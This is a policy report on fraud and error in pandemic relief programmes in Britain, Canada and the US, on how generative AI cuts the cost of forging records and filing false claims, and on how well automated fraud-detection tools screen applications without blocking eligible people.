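Britain's other guaranteed loans offer a partial test of whether the size of the guarantee was the main cause of losses. By September 2025, about 27 percent of Bounce Back lending was in arrears or default, or had led to a claim on the guarantee. The figure was 4 percent in the Coronavirus Business Interruption Loan Scheme, where the government guaranteed 80 percent of each loan, and 16 percent in the later Recovery Loan Scheme, where it guaranteed only 70 percent. If the guarantee were the main cause, the Recovery Loan Scheme should have had the lowest rate. But the programs served different businesses and applied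 different credit checks, and these rates include honest failures as well as fraud.

### What the records couldn't show

The wage scheme's biggest weakness was that payroll records show whether someone has a job, but not whether they are working. HMRC estimates that employers wrongly claimed £2.3 billion for staff who were working, almost two-thirds of the scheme's total losses.

Some of these employers cheated and others misunderstood the rules. Until July 2020, employers could not claim for an employee who did any work. After that, they could bring employees back part-time and claim for the hours not worked. Claiming for someone who worked part-time therefore broke the rules in June but could be partly or wholly legitimate in July.

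Organized crime accounted for less than 1 percent of the loss. The self-employed scheme was more exposed, probably because a criminal could use one taxpayer's stolen details without controlling an employer's account. Organized crime made up 36 percent of the losses on its first three grants. HMRC puts the total over all five grants at £260 million, or 0.9 percent of the money.

Later grants under the self-employed scheme also depended on information that wasn't in its records. Applicants had to state that they reasonably believed the pandemic would reduce their profits. For the fifth grant, they also had to report their turnover, which helped determine how much they received.

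| SEISS grant | Claims opened | Error and fraud |
|---|---|---|
| First | May 2020 | 3.3 percent |
| Second | August 2020 | 3.3 percent |
| Third | November 2020 | 3.0 percent |
| Fourth | April 2021 | 8.0 percent |
| Fifth | July 2021 | 14.1 percent |

HMRC attributes £708 million, nearly half of the scheme's total loss, to the two new tests, including £613 million to the belief test. Some claimants could not produce any evidence for what they had said they believed, and HMRC could hardly prove what their profits would have been without a pandemic. Other changes may also have contributed to the increase. The economy was reopening, so more claimants were back at work, and the last two grants admitted people who had not qualified before.

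The tests were meant to keep money from people who no longer needed it, and the error rates don't show that they were a mistake. Error rates on the early grants were low partly because the rules set few conditions. A grant paid to a plumber with plenty of work counts as correct if the rules don't consider how much work he has. HMRC says that such tests reduce overall spending even though they leave more room for error and fraud.

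### Was it the records or the tax authority?

HMRC had investigated tax fraud for generations, while the business department had two counter-fraud staff when the pandemic began. The wage and self-employed schemes might have had better results more because of HMRC's experience than because of the records.

HMRC gave every claim a risk score by comparing it with the data it held. Its automated checks blocked over 65,000 claims before payment and prevented £430 million of error and fraud. That amount is less than half a percent of what HMRC paid out, which suggests that limiting the schemes to people already on file did more to prevent fraud than screening individual claims. However, nobody can count the fraudsters who didn't apply because the rules excluded them.

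A third HMRC program helps to separate the two explanations. Eat Out to Help Out refunded restaurants for the discounts they reported giving on meals in August 2020. HMRC estimates that 8.5 percent of the money went to error and fraud, compared with about 5 percent in its other two programs. The same agency did worse when it had to rely more on what claimants told it. But HMRC describes the evidence for the 8.5 percent rate as "mild", and the margins of error overlap, so the comparison supports paying from existing records but isn't conclusive.

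Hayhoe told the committee that fraud was greatest where departments dealt with "unknown counterparties". Departments that gave money to museums, theaters or sports clubs they already worked with lost less. But one fund for zoos, a small group that officials could easily have known, still had an estimated error and fraud rate of 15.8 percent. The rate fell to 1.68 percent after auditors prompted the department to tighten its controls.

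### Getting the money back

Britain lost an estimated £10.9 billion to fraud and error across its pandemic spending and had recovered £1.8 billion by late 2025. The UK's *Government Response to the Final Report of the Covid Counter Fraud Commissioner* (2026) repeats both figures and adds that the true loss is probably higher. The £10.9 billion excludes protective equipment that the government bought but never needed.

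HMRC recovered £1.3 billion of the £1.8 billion that the government got back, or about a quarter of HMRC's estimated losses. The rest of the government recovered roughly 8 percent of its losses. An agency that pays people through their tax accounts knows who they are and will deal with them again the next year. HMRC also planned for recovering the money, with a £100 million task force.

Recovering fraudulent loans was much harder. By 2025 the government had paid banks £1.6 billion on loans the banks suspected were fraudulent and had recovered about £80 million. It spent over £38 million on an outside investigation service that recovered £7 million, according to figures put to Cheeseman at the hearing.

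Blocking companies from closing worked better. Some owners had tried to dissolve their companies without repaying, so the government objected whenever a company with an outstanding pandemic loan applied to dissolve. About 70,000 companies repaid or withdrew their applications, which Hayhoe thinks may have saved £0.9 billion. Another 180,000 remained blocked. Many of these had failed for ordinary reasons, but their owners couldn't close them because nobody had the staff to tell them apart from the frauds.

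Asking recipients to return money voluntarily produced mixed results. Employers returned over £1 billion to the wage scheme, including money they had claimed correctly but did not need. According to a minister's written answer, UK Parliament's *Fraud* (2026), a general appeal in late 2025 brought in £108,785 from eight recipients of business grants. That figure excludes loans because borrowers repaid their lenders directly. But the appeal came more than five years after the first payments, when the public had already seen how few people the government pursued.

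### Canada's attestation first, checks later

Canada's emergency benefit paid C$2,000 for each four-week period to people who had lost work. Applicants attested that they qualified, and the government left most of the checking until later.

In December 2022 Canada's Auditor General reported C$4.6 billion in overpayments to ineligible people across several pandemic benefits. She also judged that at least C$27.4 billion in payments to individuals and employers needed further investigation. The tax agency disputed the larger figure, particularly the wage subsidy portion. The auditors had used sales tax returns to assess whether employers' revenue had fallen far enough to qualify, and the agency argued that those returns did not reliably show this.

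As in the SBA's dispute with its inspector general, the larger figure counts payments worth investigating, not proven losses. The Canadian dispute also shows a limit of paying from records, since a sales tax return can be accurate without showing whether an applicant qualifies for relief.

### People outside the records

People who became self-employed in the 2019–20 tax year could not claim the self-employed scheme's first three grants because they had no earlier tax return showing the new business. HMRC first accepted 2019–20 returns for the fourth grant, which opened on April 22, 2021, more than 11 months after established traders could first claim.

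A new hairdresser in that position could have been as short of money as one with ten years of tax returns. HMRC's error rate leaves out this exclusion because it counts money paid to the wrong people but not money withheld from people in need. A scheme that turned away every new business would look better on that rate alone than one that helped them.

Many of these newer businesses could apply for Bounce Back Loans, as long as they had started before March 2020. This was an advantage of self-certification, although a loan is a poor substitute for a grant when the borrower has no income to repay it.

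The gap would be wider in countries where much of the workforce is informal, because a payroll scheme can't reach a street vendor who has never been on a payroll. South Africa's SRD grant, which drew many false applications, was meant for people with little or no income, many of whom would rarely appear in wage records.

The Institute for Government (2026), a British think tank, describes the choice between speed and risk control in the pandemic as a "fundamental trade-off". Britain's wage scheme largely avoided this trade-off for people already in the records, because HMRC could pay within days and still limit claims to known employees. The trade-off was much harder for people who weren't in the records.

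A government could reduce it by paying most people from records and offering the rest a smaller sum on their own word, with more to follow once they had proved their eligibility. Hayhoe suggested that the government could similarly have kept the £25,000 cap it first planned for the loans, and lent more later if businesses needed it. The lower cap would have halved what Brookes could take from each bank, and an honest café owner would still have had some money in May.

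## What does AI add to relief fraud?

AI makes the paperwork for relief fraud faster to produce. Software can now complete applications, invent supporting records and answer an agency's written questions, which took typists and forgers many hours in 2020. AI is much less useful for obtaining stolen identities or bank accounts, both of which a bulk filer still needs.

Most of the evidence comes from outside emergency relief. In its July 2025 study of organized groups, which covers pandemic programs, GAO states that the groups use bots and AI to submit large volumes of applications within minutes where staff review them by hand. GAO based this on officials' accounts and described no specific AI case. *AI ‘is changing the game’ in fraud threats and prevention efforts* (Graham, 2026) quotes a similar warning from Chad Bungard, chief strategy officer at the Social Security Administration's OIG,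 that "the criminals are looking towards AI to commit fraud". Bungard's remark is an informed opinion, but it doesn't indicate how much fraud involves AI.

Court cases and agency figures from student aid and Medicaid are more specific. Those programs run all year, but they share some problems with emergency relief, such as paying claims that staff cannot easily verify. For other obstacles, the effect of AI is still projected from what the technology can do.

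| What a bulk filer needs | What AI changes | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Identities | Little for stolen ones; makes invented ones cheaper | Similar programs: officials and a vendor |
| Plausible documents | Removes most of the work | Similar programs: guilty pleas |
| Completed forms | Lowers the cost | Relief programs: officials' accounts; similar programs: agency figures |
| Answers to follow-up calls | Could lower the cost | Projected |
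| Passing a face or video check | Could weaken the check | Projected |
| An account to receive money | Little | Similar programs: officials' accounts |

### Identities

Generative AI may help thieves collect more stolen identities, though they had plenty before it. The Department of Education (2025) warned in December that scammers had built fake college websites with AI-generated content, videos and chatbots to trick people into applying or paying fees. An application to a fake college could give a thief many of the details that a relief claim requires. But the department describes the sites as scams against students and does not connect them to false claims for aid.

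AI probably does more for people who invent identities. Bracken (2026), in *Fighting fraud at financial agencies is ‘all about prevention’ and collaboration*, reports that it is easier than ever "to spin up fake identities". ExecutiveGov describes a case publicized by Socure, a company that sells identity checks to governments, in which nearly 25,000 synthetic identities were used to support over 35,000 applications, often within 48 hours of being created. A script without AI could also have worked at that speed.

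Invented people are easier to catch, because a Social Security match would reject a real number attached to a made-up name. If agencies run that match before paying, a thief gains little from easy-to-make synthetic identities.

### Plausible documents

The strongest evidence on AI comes from Housing Stabilization Services, a now-closed Minnesota program. It used Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans with low incomes, to pay companies to help people with disabilities find and keep housing.

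The IRS's *Fraud tourists plead guilty to Minneapolis Medicaid fraud* (2026) describes how Anthony Jefferson and Lester Brown traveled repeatedly from Philadelphia to Minneapolis to sign people up at homeless shelters and subsidized housing. They took about $3.5 million for services they never provided to some 230 people. When insurers asked for records, the two men invented emails about their clients and used ChatGPT to write client notes. Jefferson also signed some notes with the names of nonexistent employees, according to the IRS's *Six additional defendants charged, one defendant pleads guilty in ongoing fraud schemes*. Both men pleaded guilty in February 2026.

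Four other men pleaded guilty that July to a similar fraud worth about $2.2 million. According to the Justice Department's *Four Men Plead Guilty to $2M Minnesota Medicaid Fraud*, they had signed up about 350 people and done nothing for them, and when asked for proof, they too used ChatGPT to fabricate records.

Neither group needed AI to start its scheme. The first began in February 2022 and the second in April, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. The defendants turned to it when they had to produce evidence for claims they had already made.

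AI was most useful to them at that point because false records take time to write. A year of weekly visit notes for Jefferson and Brown's 230 clients would have run to almost 12,000 entries. A forger spending ten minutes on each would need about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work. A chatbot could draft the notes in a small fraction of that time.

These defendants were convicted despite their invented records, but convictions are not a measure of how often such records work, since a successful forgery may never reach a court. The Justice Department calls AI-assisted fraud against health programs a "burgeoning trend" but gives no count.

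Agencies that pay quickly also receive forged documents. Bracken reports that when people rush to recover money from closed banks, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which protects depositors when American banks fail, sees forged identities and documents, some with pictures of dead people. The FDIC official who described them did not say how many involved AI.

In disaster aid, the document might be a photograph. An image generator could add floodwater to a picture of a real kitchen, or replace a sound roof with a damaged one. FEMA usually sends an inspector to the house, so a fake picture would do little to help a dishonest applicant. It would be more useful against a charity or local government that paid claims based on photographs alone. This is a projection, and an agency could test it by visiting a random sample of the photographed homes.

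The paperwork that Congress added to pandemic programs probably deterred mainly people who were unwilling to forge it. It deters fewer people when forging takes less effort. Tax and wage records that an agency gets directly from the tax authority or employer remain more useful.

### Completed forms

The best evidence of mass false applications since the pandemic comes from student aid. Hayes (2026), in *'Ghost student' scammers are using AI to steal financial aid*, reports that thieves use stolen identities to submit AI-generated applications to community colleges. They enroll as the victims, collect the aid and leave the victims with the loans.

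Nearly a third of applications to California colleges in 2024 were fraudulent, according to Hayes, and they cost $13 million in state and federal money. If each successful fake student received $5,000, only 2,600 would have succeeded. The colleges may have missed others, but the figures suggest that filing took so little effort that it was worthwhile for thieves even if most applications failed.

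The Department of Education says it uncovered nearly $90 million in fraudulently paid aid, including more than $40 million that went to companies using bots disguised as students. The bot payments are good evidence of automation but weaker evidence of AI, because the department does not say what the bots could do, and a bot can be a simple script that fills in forms.

The Department of Education's larger figures are harder to use because they don't separate fraud by bots from fraud by people typing by hand. The department says that new identity checks prevented more than $1 billion in student aid fraud in 2025, some of it attempted by "AI bots pretending to be students". In July 2026 it raised its total to nearly $2 billion. The Department of Education OIG's *Fiscal Year 2026 Management Challenges Facing the U.S. Department of Education* (2026) repeats the $1 billion figure but describes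 it as "improper disbursements", a category that can include honest mistakes.

The Department of Education has also become less careful in describing past losses. Its *U.S. Secretary of Education Linda McMahon Issues Statement*, from June 2026, says the previous administration allowed criminals to steal "billions", but six months earlier the department had reported $90 million in fraudulent payments. The department routinely blames that administration in its statements, which gives it a reason to prefer large numbers.

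Scripts could already fill in forms in 2020, but writing and maintaining them may have cost more than hiring typists. AI models now write and repair code, and AI agents can work through an unfamiliar website without a custom script. Officials told GAO that because AI and bots are widely available, an individual can operate at a level similar to that of an organized group.

### Answers to follow-up calls

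Agencies often ask questions when an application looks odd. Fraudsters can easily use chatbots to answer written questions, but using AI voices to answer calls about relief claims is still a projection.

Fraud groups could use AI voices to deceive or pressure program staff by phone. A state official told GAO that some groups called customer service or a state representative after a denial, to get the benefit or pressure program staff. In the COVID-19 EIDL program, staff cleared several warnings about one false application after talking to the applicant. With a convincing AI voice, one person could hold many such conversations at once. Even failed calls would do some harm by occupying operators, and storm survivors already struggled to reach FEMA by phone in 2008.

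But agencies can overreact to phone fraud. In spring 2025 the Social Security Administration added fraud checks for benefit claims made by telephone. Government Executive's *DOGE went looking for phone fraud at SSA* (2025) reports that the checks found only two likely fraudulent claims among more than 110,000. According to an internal document, the checks slowed retirement claims by 25 percent. They may have missed some skillful callers, but two suspicious claims are too few to justify that much delay.

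Calls that redirect an existing payment seem riskier than calls that make a new claim. A September 2025 audit, listed in SSA OIG's *News Posts*, found that Social Security recipients had not authorized some of the changes made to their bank details by telephone, and that some payments were misdirected as a result. A relief agency worried about AI voices would do better to start by protecting bank account changes than by slowing every new claim.

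### Face and video checks

Identity-proofing, the pandemic fraud check with the best evidence behind it, included selfies and video calls. If AI let thieves pass these reliably, it would do more damage than it would by making forms easier to fill out, because a stolen identity with correct details would again be enough to claim relief.

Bloomberg Government's *Education Department Initiates Student Aid Fraud Detection Tool* (2026) reports that since April 2026, the Department of Education has required applicants whom its screening marks as high-risk to provide government identification and pass a live camera check. The department said in June that the screening had prevented more than $100 million in fraud. It did not say how many thieves had failed the camera check or how many real students had given up.

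Bracken reports that the FDIC already sees people using obituary photographs to try to gain access to accounts. A live check should stop someone holding up a still picture, but AI can animate that picture or place one person's face over another's in a video.

The most important unknown among the six obstacles is how often these fakes pass. The rate will also vary between agencies, since one may compare a selfie with an official photograph on file while another compares it only with a license the applicant uploaded. In the second case, a thief could fake both pictures to match.

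### An account to receive money

A thief still has to collect the money, and AI does little to help with that. Washington State got much of its money back after the 2020 attack because banks stopped the payments before thieves could collect them.

Agencies can also check an account before they pay. When someone changes the bank details for a Social Security payment, the Social Security Administration can ask the Treasury whether the new account looks legitimate. This check does not depend on how convincing the caller or the documents were. Bracken reports that Justin Marsico, who runs the Treasury's financial integrity office, said this check alone had stopped tens of millions of dollars in fraud.

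AI could weaken this defense indirectly. Many banks open accounts online, so a thief might be able to use a fake video to open one in the victim's name. The Treasury might then find nothing wrong because the name matches. Using many such accounts would still be risky, because each bank could freeze the money and keep records that help investigators trace it.

### When does a false application pay?

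A false application is financially worthwhile when its chance of success multiplied by the benefit is greater than its cost, so the break-even success rate is the cost divided by the benefit.

Suppose, for illustration, that the benefit is $1,000, a stolen identity and an account cost $30 per attempt, and the labor of filing costs $20. Each attempt then costs $50, so the thief breaks even if 5 percent of attempts succeed. If AI makes the labor nearly free, the cost falls to about $30 and the break-even rate to about 3 percent.

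| Per attempt | Identity and account | Labor | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed by hand | $30 | $20 | 5 percent |
| Filed with AI | $30 | Almost $0 | 3 percent |
| Filed with AI, cheaper identity and account | $10 | Almost $0 | 1 percent |

AI makes fraud profitable against a program that stops between 95 and 97 percent of false applications. At a 4 percent success rate, a thief who files by hand loses an average of $10 per attempt, while one who uses AI earns $10. If the program stops more than 97 percent, neither makes money unless identities or accounts also become cheaper.

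Thieves can spread those costs by reusing an identity and account. Over ten applications in different states, the $30 would come to $3 per application. The break-even rate would then be 2.3 percent by hand and 0.3 percent with AI. Cheap labor therefore helps thieves most when agencies don't compare claims with one another. Matching claims across states would push the cost of each attempt back toward $30, because a reused identity would soon stop working.

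The labor that AI saves matters less when the benefit is larger. Washington State's false claims in May 2020 averaged about $5,700. At that amount, a thief breaks even if 0.9 percent of claims succeed when filed by hand, or 0.5 percent when filed with AI. Thieves that spring were succeeding far more often than that.

The example leaves out the risk of prison, which makes fraud less attractive to anyone the police can reach. It also holds the success rate fixed, although a surge of applications can change it.

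### Overwhelming the reviewers

GAO notes that when groups use bots and AI to submit a sudden large volume of applications, reviewers can have less time to inspect each document. If false applications double the number an agency receives and its staff stays the same, reviewers can either spend half as long on each application or let the queue grow.

Reviewers let more fraud through when extra applications rush them. In the example above, attempts with a 2 percent success rate would lose money even with AI. If rushed reviews raised the rate to 4 percent, the same attempts would become profitable and encourage more fraud. Thieves would not have to coordinate, since each one's applications would take up time that staff could have spent on the others.

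Keeping reviews careful makes honest applicants wait longer. Some applications are also harder to review than before. A crude forgery with the wrong address takes a minute to reject, but an invented set of business accounts whose figures add up may take an hour and a call to a bank.

The Education Department's student aid office shows how little spare capacity an agency may have. It had fewer than 900 employees in fiscal year 2025, about 40 percent fewer than a year earlier, according to the department's Office of Inspector General. The office delivers more than $120 billion a year to over 9.9 million students and their families. Contractors and colleges do much of the work, so the shortage is less severe than the staff count suggests, but the department was cutting staff while colleges were reporting that fraud rings were targeting them heavily.

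Attempts that take little effort can also help thieves find a program's weak points. Officials at the federal agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, told GAO that suppliers had submitted false charges for catheters to test the agency's payment process before submitting many more. The agency said it stopped over 99 percent of the payments, preventing more than $4.2 billion from going out. It could do this because it was monitoring claim volume and had the power to suspend payments. A new relief program would have no normal claim volume to use for comparison.

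### AI and capture

AI does least to help fraudsters pass identity checks and get bank accounts. Companies and nonprofits with a real role in a relief program do not need that help, because they can pass the checks under their own names and already have accounts. They still have to produce paperwork, which AI makes easy. The Minnesota defendants were in this position because they had enrolled their companies as Medicaid providers.

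AI could also have produced the attendance lists and invoices in the Feeding Our Future fraud, which claimed payment for children nobody had fed. But an inspector who visited at a claimed mealtime could still have seen that the children were not there.

A contract dispute from August 2026 shows how hard it can be to prove that AI was used in a forgery. Venergy, a construction management company, sought about $4.23 million from the US Department of Veterans Affairs for contract delays. Washington Technology's *Contractor may have used AI to falsify payment dispute financial documents* (2026) reports that the department's damages expert could not reconcile the company's audited accounts with information received earlier. The department alleged that someone had used electronic white boxes to hide schedules of earnings and contracts.

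The Civilian Board of Contract Appeals concluded that the department would have faced a claim inflated by more than $1.1 million if nobody had noticed the changes. As a penalty, the board dismissed the $4.23 million claim, but it let the company continue its appeal against losing the contract.

The evidence that AI was involved is weak. Venergy's chief executive testified that a former employee who liked Grok, an AI model, would have had access to the executive's Adobe account. The executive did not know whether that employee had changed the documents, and the company had not asked. Ordinary software can put a white box over part of a page, so AI is only one possible explanation.

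Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, told the reporters that detecting AI fraud depends on whistleblowers or on mistakes that people can easily see. She expects detection to become harder, which is likely for documents that an agency has to judge by appearance. In Venergy's case, though, the expert could compare the accounts with other information, and would have been just as likely to spot a conflict if the alterations had been invisible.

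Some companies have submitted filings with AI-like errors in contract disputes, apparently through carelessness. GAO, which also rules on complaints about federal contract awards, could not find four decisions cited by a bidder for janitorial work worth up to $50 million. The bidder apologized for errors that "bear the hallmarks" of AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Janitor Firm Loses Protest of VA Procurement, Ducks AI Sanction* (2026). *Beware the Hallmarks of AI*, by the law firm PilieroMazza, describes a similar case involving a company that maintains surgical instruments. GAO could catch these errors by looking for the decisions, but an invented note about a visit to a homeless client would be much harder to check because there may be no outside record of the visit.

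AI could also flood agencies with truthful grant applications and supply offers. One consultant could tailor hundreds to different programs in the time it used to take to write one. The same tools would help small charities that cannot afford a grant writer and could reduce the advantage of larger organizations that can.

A flood of AI-written offers might still favor people with connections, as Britain's high-priority lane for protective equipment did. If British officials had received ten times as many offers, all competently written, they would have had an even stronger reason to start with companies recommended by someone they knew. AI could therefore increase capture even if every applicant told the truth.

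Agencies may respond by using AI to read the bids. *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?* (Robles, 2026) describes a company's lawsuit alleging that the US Army used AI inappropriately in awarding a $450 million contract. The allegation is unproven, but Robles reports that the Defense Department increasingly uses AI in "high-impact" bid evaluations. If relief agencies did the same, bidders would have a reason to tailor their bids to the software. Companies that bid often would learn how to do this sooner than a local supplier applying for the first time.

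### Did thieves need AI?

The pandemic gives skeptics a strong argument that AI will change little. Thieves stole large sums from unemployment programs before ChatGPT existed, using stolen data, hired typists and probably simple scripts.

Evidence from student aid also partly supports the skeptics. The Department of Education says that under the previous administration's rules, fewer than 1 percent of students had to verify their identity after applying for aid. Thieves with stolen identities could have exploited that without AI. At the forum Bracken covered, Eric Rivera, an audit official at the Export-Import Bank's OIG, said, "It's not necessarily that fraud has changed," but added that it had become more sophisticated.

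The skeptics are right that AI adds little to fraud against programs that accept a signature as proof. If half of all false claims succeed, the thief in the earlier example makes an average of $450 per attempt by hand and $470 with AI, so almost anyone willing to commit the fraud would do it with or without AI.

But agencies have added checks since 2020, and AI matters more to a thief who has to get past them. Bracken reports that 99 percent of government programs had signed up to use Do Not Pay by October 2026, up from 4 percent a year earlier. As checks make fewer attempts succeed, the profitability of fraud depends more on the cost of each attempt. Some checks adopted during the pandemic, such as requests for documents and selfies, also rely on evidence that AI can help fake.

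Labor may also have limited bulk filing more than the total losses suggest. Fatiu Lawal had more than 14,000 stolen identities, but he and his partner filed only about 1,700 claims. At half an hour per claim, filing for another 12,000 people would have taken 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work. With AI, one person could probably have filed those claims in days. But the pair may instead have been short of accounts to receive the money, in which case faster filing would have helped them much less.

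Filing alone with software also has advantages that the break-even calculation leaves out. The person filing doesn't have to find, pay or trust typists, and has fewer accomplices who could keep the money or testify in court.

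## Can governments use AI to catch fraud without blocking people who qualify?

Software can score applications much faster than people can read them, so an agency can screen everyone in an emergency without delaying most payments. But some of the people it flags qualify, and they may wait weeks or months for someone to review their cases. Agencies that published results in 2026 mostly counted flags and dollars, which doesn't show how many eligible people they stopped.

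### How the tools work

Agencies combine four main methods. The simplest is a rule, a fixed test written by staff, such as holding any application with a dead person's Social Security number. Staff can explain a rule to the applicant it stops and change it if it is wrong. Rules can also catch a lot of misspent money without AI. GAO's chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, told Congress in his January 2026 testimony, *Fraud and Improper Payments*, that the SBA had used a rules-based tool on its early PPP loans and found $4.7 billion in loans that went to ineligible borrowers or that borrowers spent on things the program did not allow.

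A supervised model learns from old applications that people have labeled as honest or fraudulent, then scores new ones by how closely they resemble each group. It can pick up combinations that nobody would think to write as a rule, such as a new business, a week-old bank account and a suspiciously round payroll figure. But it also learns any mistakes in the labels. If past reviewers treated relatives at one address as a fraud ring, the model will give large households higher fraud scores. If investigators mostly caught clumsy fraud, the model will be best at detecting that kind.

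Anomaly detection looks for applications that differ from the rest. It needs no labeled examples of fraud, so it can pick up a scheme that investigators have never seen. But unusual applicants are often honest. The only fishing business in an inland county would stand out even if every figure on its form were true. A new relief program also has no past applications to show what normal ones look like.

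Graph analysis connects applications that share details. Each bank account, address or phone number becomes a point, and a line joins it to every application that lists it. If one application shares a phone number with a second, and the second shares a bank account with a third, the graph puts all three in one group, even though the first and third share no details. The Pandemic Response Accountability Committee (PRAC) has a graph with 622 million points and 1.65 billion connections.

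A link between applications doesn't show who lied. Dieffenbach (2026) describes an Alabama woman who received 114 months in prison for trying to obtain over $14 million from three pandemic programs. She charged other people fees to file their applications, whether or not they qualified. A graph could link her clients through any details she reused, but some of them may have thought they were paying for ordinary help with a form.

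| Method | What it is good at finding | Honest people it may flag |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Known warning signs | People with typing errors or outdated records |
| Supervised model | Applications like past fraud | People who resemble those whom reviewers wrongly suspected |
| Anomaly detection | New schemes | People with unusual businesses or circumstances |
| Graph analysis | Bulk filing | Relatives, neighbors and clients of the same accountant |

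### PRAC's Fraud Prevention Engine

PRAC's Fraud Prevention Engine uses rules, supervised models and anomaly detection, and can find links such as a bank account shared by supposedly unrelated applicants. PRAC trained it on about 5 million COVID-19 EIDL applications, and it can review about 20,000 applications a second. At that speed, scoring the 14 million applications that the SBA had received by July 2020 would have taken about 12 minutes.

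Dieffenbach told Congress in January 2026 that the engine would find either no problem with an application, an irregularity such as an invalid identifier, or significant signs of a fraud scheme. PRAC and the agency's inspector general would examine applications in the last group and decide whether to investigate. The agency would still have to resolve the irregularities, many of which could be honest mistakes.

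PRAC estimates that if the engine had existed in March 2020, it would have flagged potentially tens of billions of dollars for further scrutiny before the money was paid out. That is plausible given the size of the losses, but it is weak evidence of the engine's accuracy, because a tool that flagged every COVID-19 EIDL loan would have flagged $385 billion. To show that the engine is accurate, PRAC would also need to report how much of the flagged money was going to honest applicants.

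The estimate also has a timing problem, because the supervised models look for patterns from pandemic fraud cases, which nobody had in March 2020. In the next emergency, the engine would already be trained and PRAC would have its list of more than 15 million suspicious account numbers, addresses and other identifiers. But thieves would have had years to change their methods, and the engine would have to work on a program with different rules and applicants.

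Dieffenbach called the engine a proof of concept and promised to publish its results. The Pandemic Response Accountability Committee has since reported "continued development" of its fraud prevention tools but does not appear to have published results from live applications.

### Results from live programs

The closest comparison in use today is a British model that screens requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. Like emergency relief, the advances go to people who can't wait for a normal payment. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that over three years the model correctly flagged about 2,300 claims a year, less than 0.2 percent of applications.

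The Department for Work and Pensions says the model is "three times better at identifying fraud risk" and that people always make the final decision. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, questioned whether such small gains justify the tool. The number of correct flags isn't enough to judge whether they do. It could be low because few applicants lied, because the model missed most who did, or because the department had too few staff to follow up more cases. The number of honest people the model flagged matters just as much.

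Early American figures are similarly incomplete. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the Education Department's new student aid screening had flagged about 300,000 applications worth $60 million in less than three weeks. That averages $200 per application, far less than a typical student loan, so many of the flagged applicants may never have been close to receiving money. A flag alone doesn't establish fraud, though officials called the applications fraudulent.

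The Treasury has had a better result with check fraud, which is easier to verify than fraud in relief claims. Its AI-assisted screening of government checks prevented or recovered more than $1.9 billion over fiscal years 2024 and 2025, according to Biometric Update's *New report warns federal fraud controls are falling behind*. The Treasury has a record of each check's payee and amount, so it can often tell quickly whether a flagged check is fraudulent. A relief agency has no similar record to check when a self-employed hairdresser reports losing customers.

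### The SBA and Palantir

In January 2026 the SBA signed a $300,000 contract with the data analysis company Palantir for a fraud prevention pilot. That July, SBA (2026) announced that it was expanding its use of Palantir's software to find suspicious patterns and investigative leads in its pandemic loans. It also said it had suspended over 150,000 borrowers who were tied to more than $10 billion in suspected fraud across five states, including 112,000 borrowers in California.

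Palantir may not be responsible for all the suspensions, because some came before the announcement. According to FedScoop, the contract became public days after the SBA announced the suspension of 6,900 borrowers in Minnesota. The Star Tribune's *Small Business Administration bans thousands of Minnesota borrowers over suspected pandemic-era fraud* reported that the agency did not explain what had prompted its review there.

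Many of the SBA's flags were also years old. In April 2026, the agency sent the Treasury 562,000 delinquent loans, worth $22.2 billion, for collection. It had flagged these loans under the previous administration (SBA, 2026). The agency also estimated that at least $200 billion of its pandemic loans were fraudulent, according to Fox Business' *Biden admin 'deliberately protected' 562K pandemic-era loans in $22.2B suspected fraud scheme*. In 2023, it had disputed a similar figure from its inspector general.

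By mid-September the SBA had suspended nearly 870,000 borrowers, tied to an estimated $39 billion, according to IANS's *US suspends 870,000 borrowers over suspected fraud* (2026). In 2023 the agency had estimated $36 billion in likely fraud and expected to refer about 744,000 loans, grants and awards to its inspector general. Because the two estimates are close, the new total may consist largely of cases the agency already suspected. The public figures don't show how many cases Palantir's software added.

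They also don't show how many of the suspended borrowers committed fraud. When reporters asked Vice President JD Vance how many had been convicted and how much money the government had recovered, he gave no figures. He acknowledged that "mistakes sometimes happen" and said borrowers could appeal.

Suspended borrowers cannot get SBA disaster loans, so a café owner whom the agency wrongly suspended over a 2020 loan could be refused help after a flood in 2027. In February 2026, the US Federation of Worker Cooperatives told its members in *Update on SBA loans affecting green card holders, California and Minnesota businesses* (2026) that it was still unclear what a suspension involved.

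In late September, the SBA's inspector general criticized the agency's oversight of AI. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the SBA had not convened its AI governance board, finished an AI strategy or set up a way to identify "high-impact" uses. It had also left the fraud pilot out of its public list of AI projects.

SBA managers said the pilot was not high-impact, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed and has the better argument, since a fraud flag can lead to a debt collection notice or the loss of disaster aid. The White House budget office requires extra safeguards for high-impact uses, including testing before launch, human oversight and a way to appeal. The SBA accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to improve how it identifies such uses.

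### What Do Not Pay can add

The Treasury's Do Not Pay service mostly uses simple matching. Its recent growth may matter more than a better model would, because many programs previously could not use all of its data. Almost every federal program had signed up by October 2026. Biometric Update reports that the Treasury and the White House budget office had shortened the legal process for full access from more than a year to a few months.

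The Treasury reported screening about $3.7 trillion in payments in fiscal year 2026 (Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, 2026). This total shows how widely the government now screens payments, but not how many bad payments the screening stopped. The results for death records are clearer. In the first year of a pilot that gave Do Not Pay the Social Security Administration's full death records, the records helped the Treasury identify, prevent or recover $113.5 million, about 23 times the pilot's cost.

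The date of death still matters, as it did in PRAC's search of small-business applications. Thomas describes a preliminary GAO search that found over 58,000 dead people among recipients of a health insurance tax credit, but only 7,000 of them had died before they enrolled.

The service also lacked some important data. Federal News Network reported that Treasury official Renata Miskell told Congress in January that Treasury wanted to check taxpayer and Social Security numbers directly with the agencies that hold them. PRAC's Social Security match shows why that would be useful. At the time, the Social Security Administration's duty to share its full death records was due to expire in December 2026.

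### Why accurate tools still create long queues

Suppose 1 million people apply for relief and 5 percent of the applications are false. A tool catches 80 percent of the false applications and wrongly flags 4 percent of the honest ones. It flags 40,000 of the 50,000 false applications and 38,000 of the 950,000 honest ones. Almost half of the flags are wrong, even though the tool clears 96 percent of the honest applications, because honest applications outnumber false ones by 19 to 1.

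If staff can review 500 cases a day, they will need 156 days to review the 78,000 flags. An honest applicant halfway through the queue would wait 78 days.

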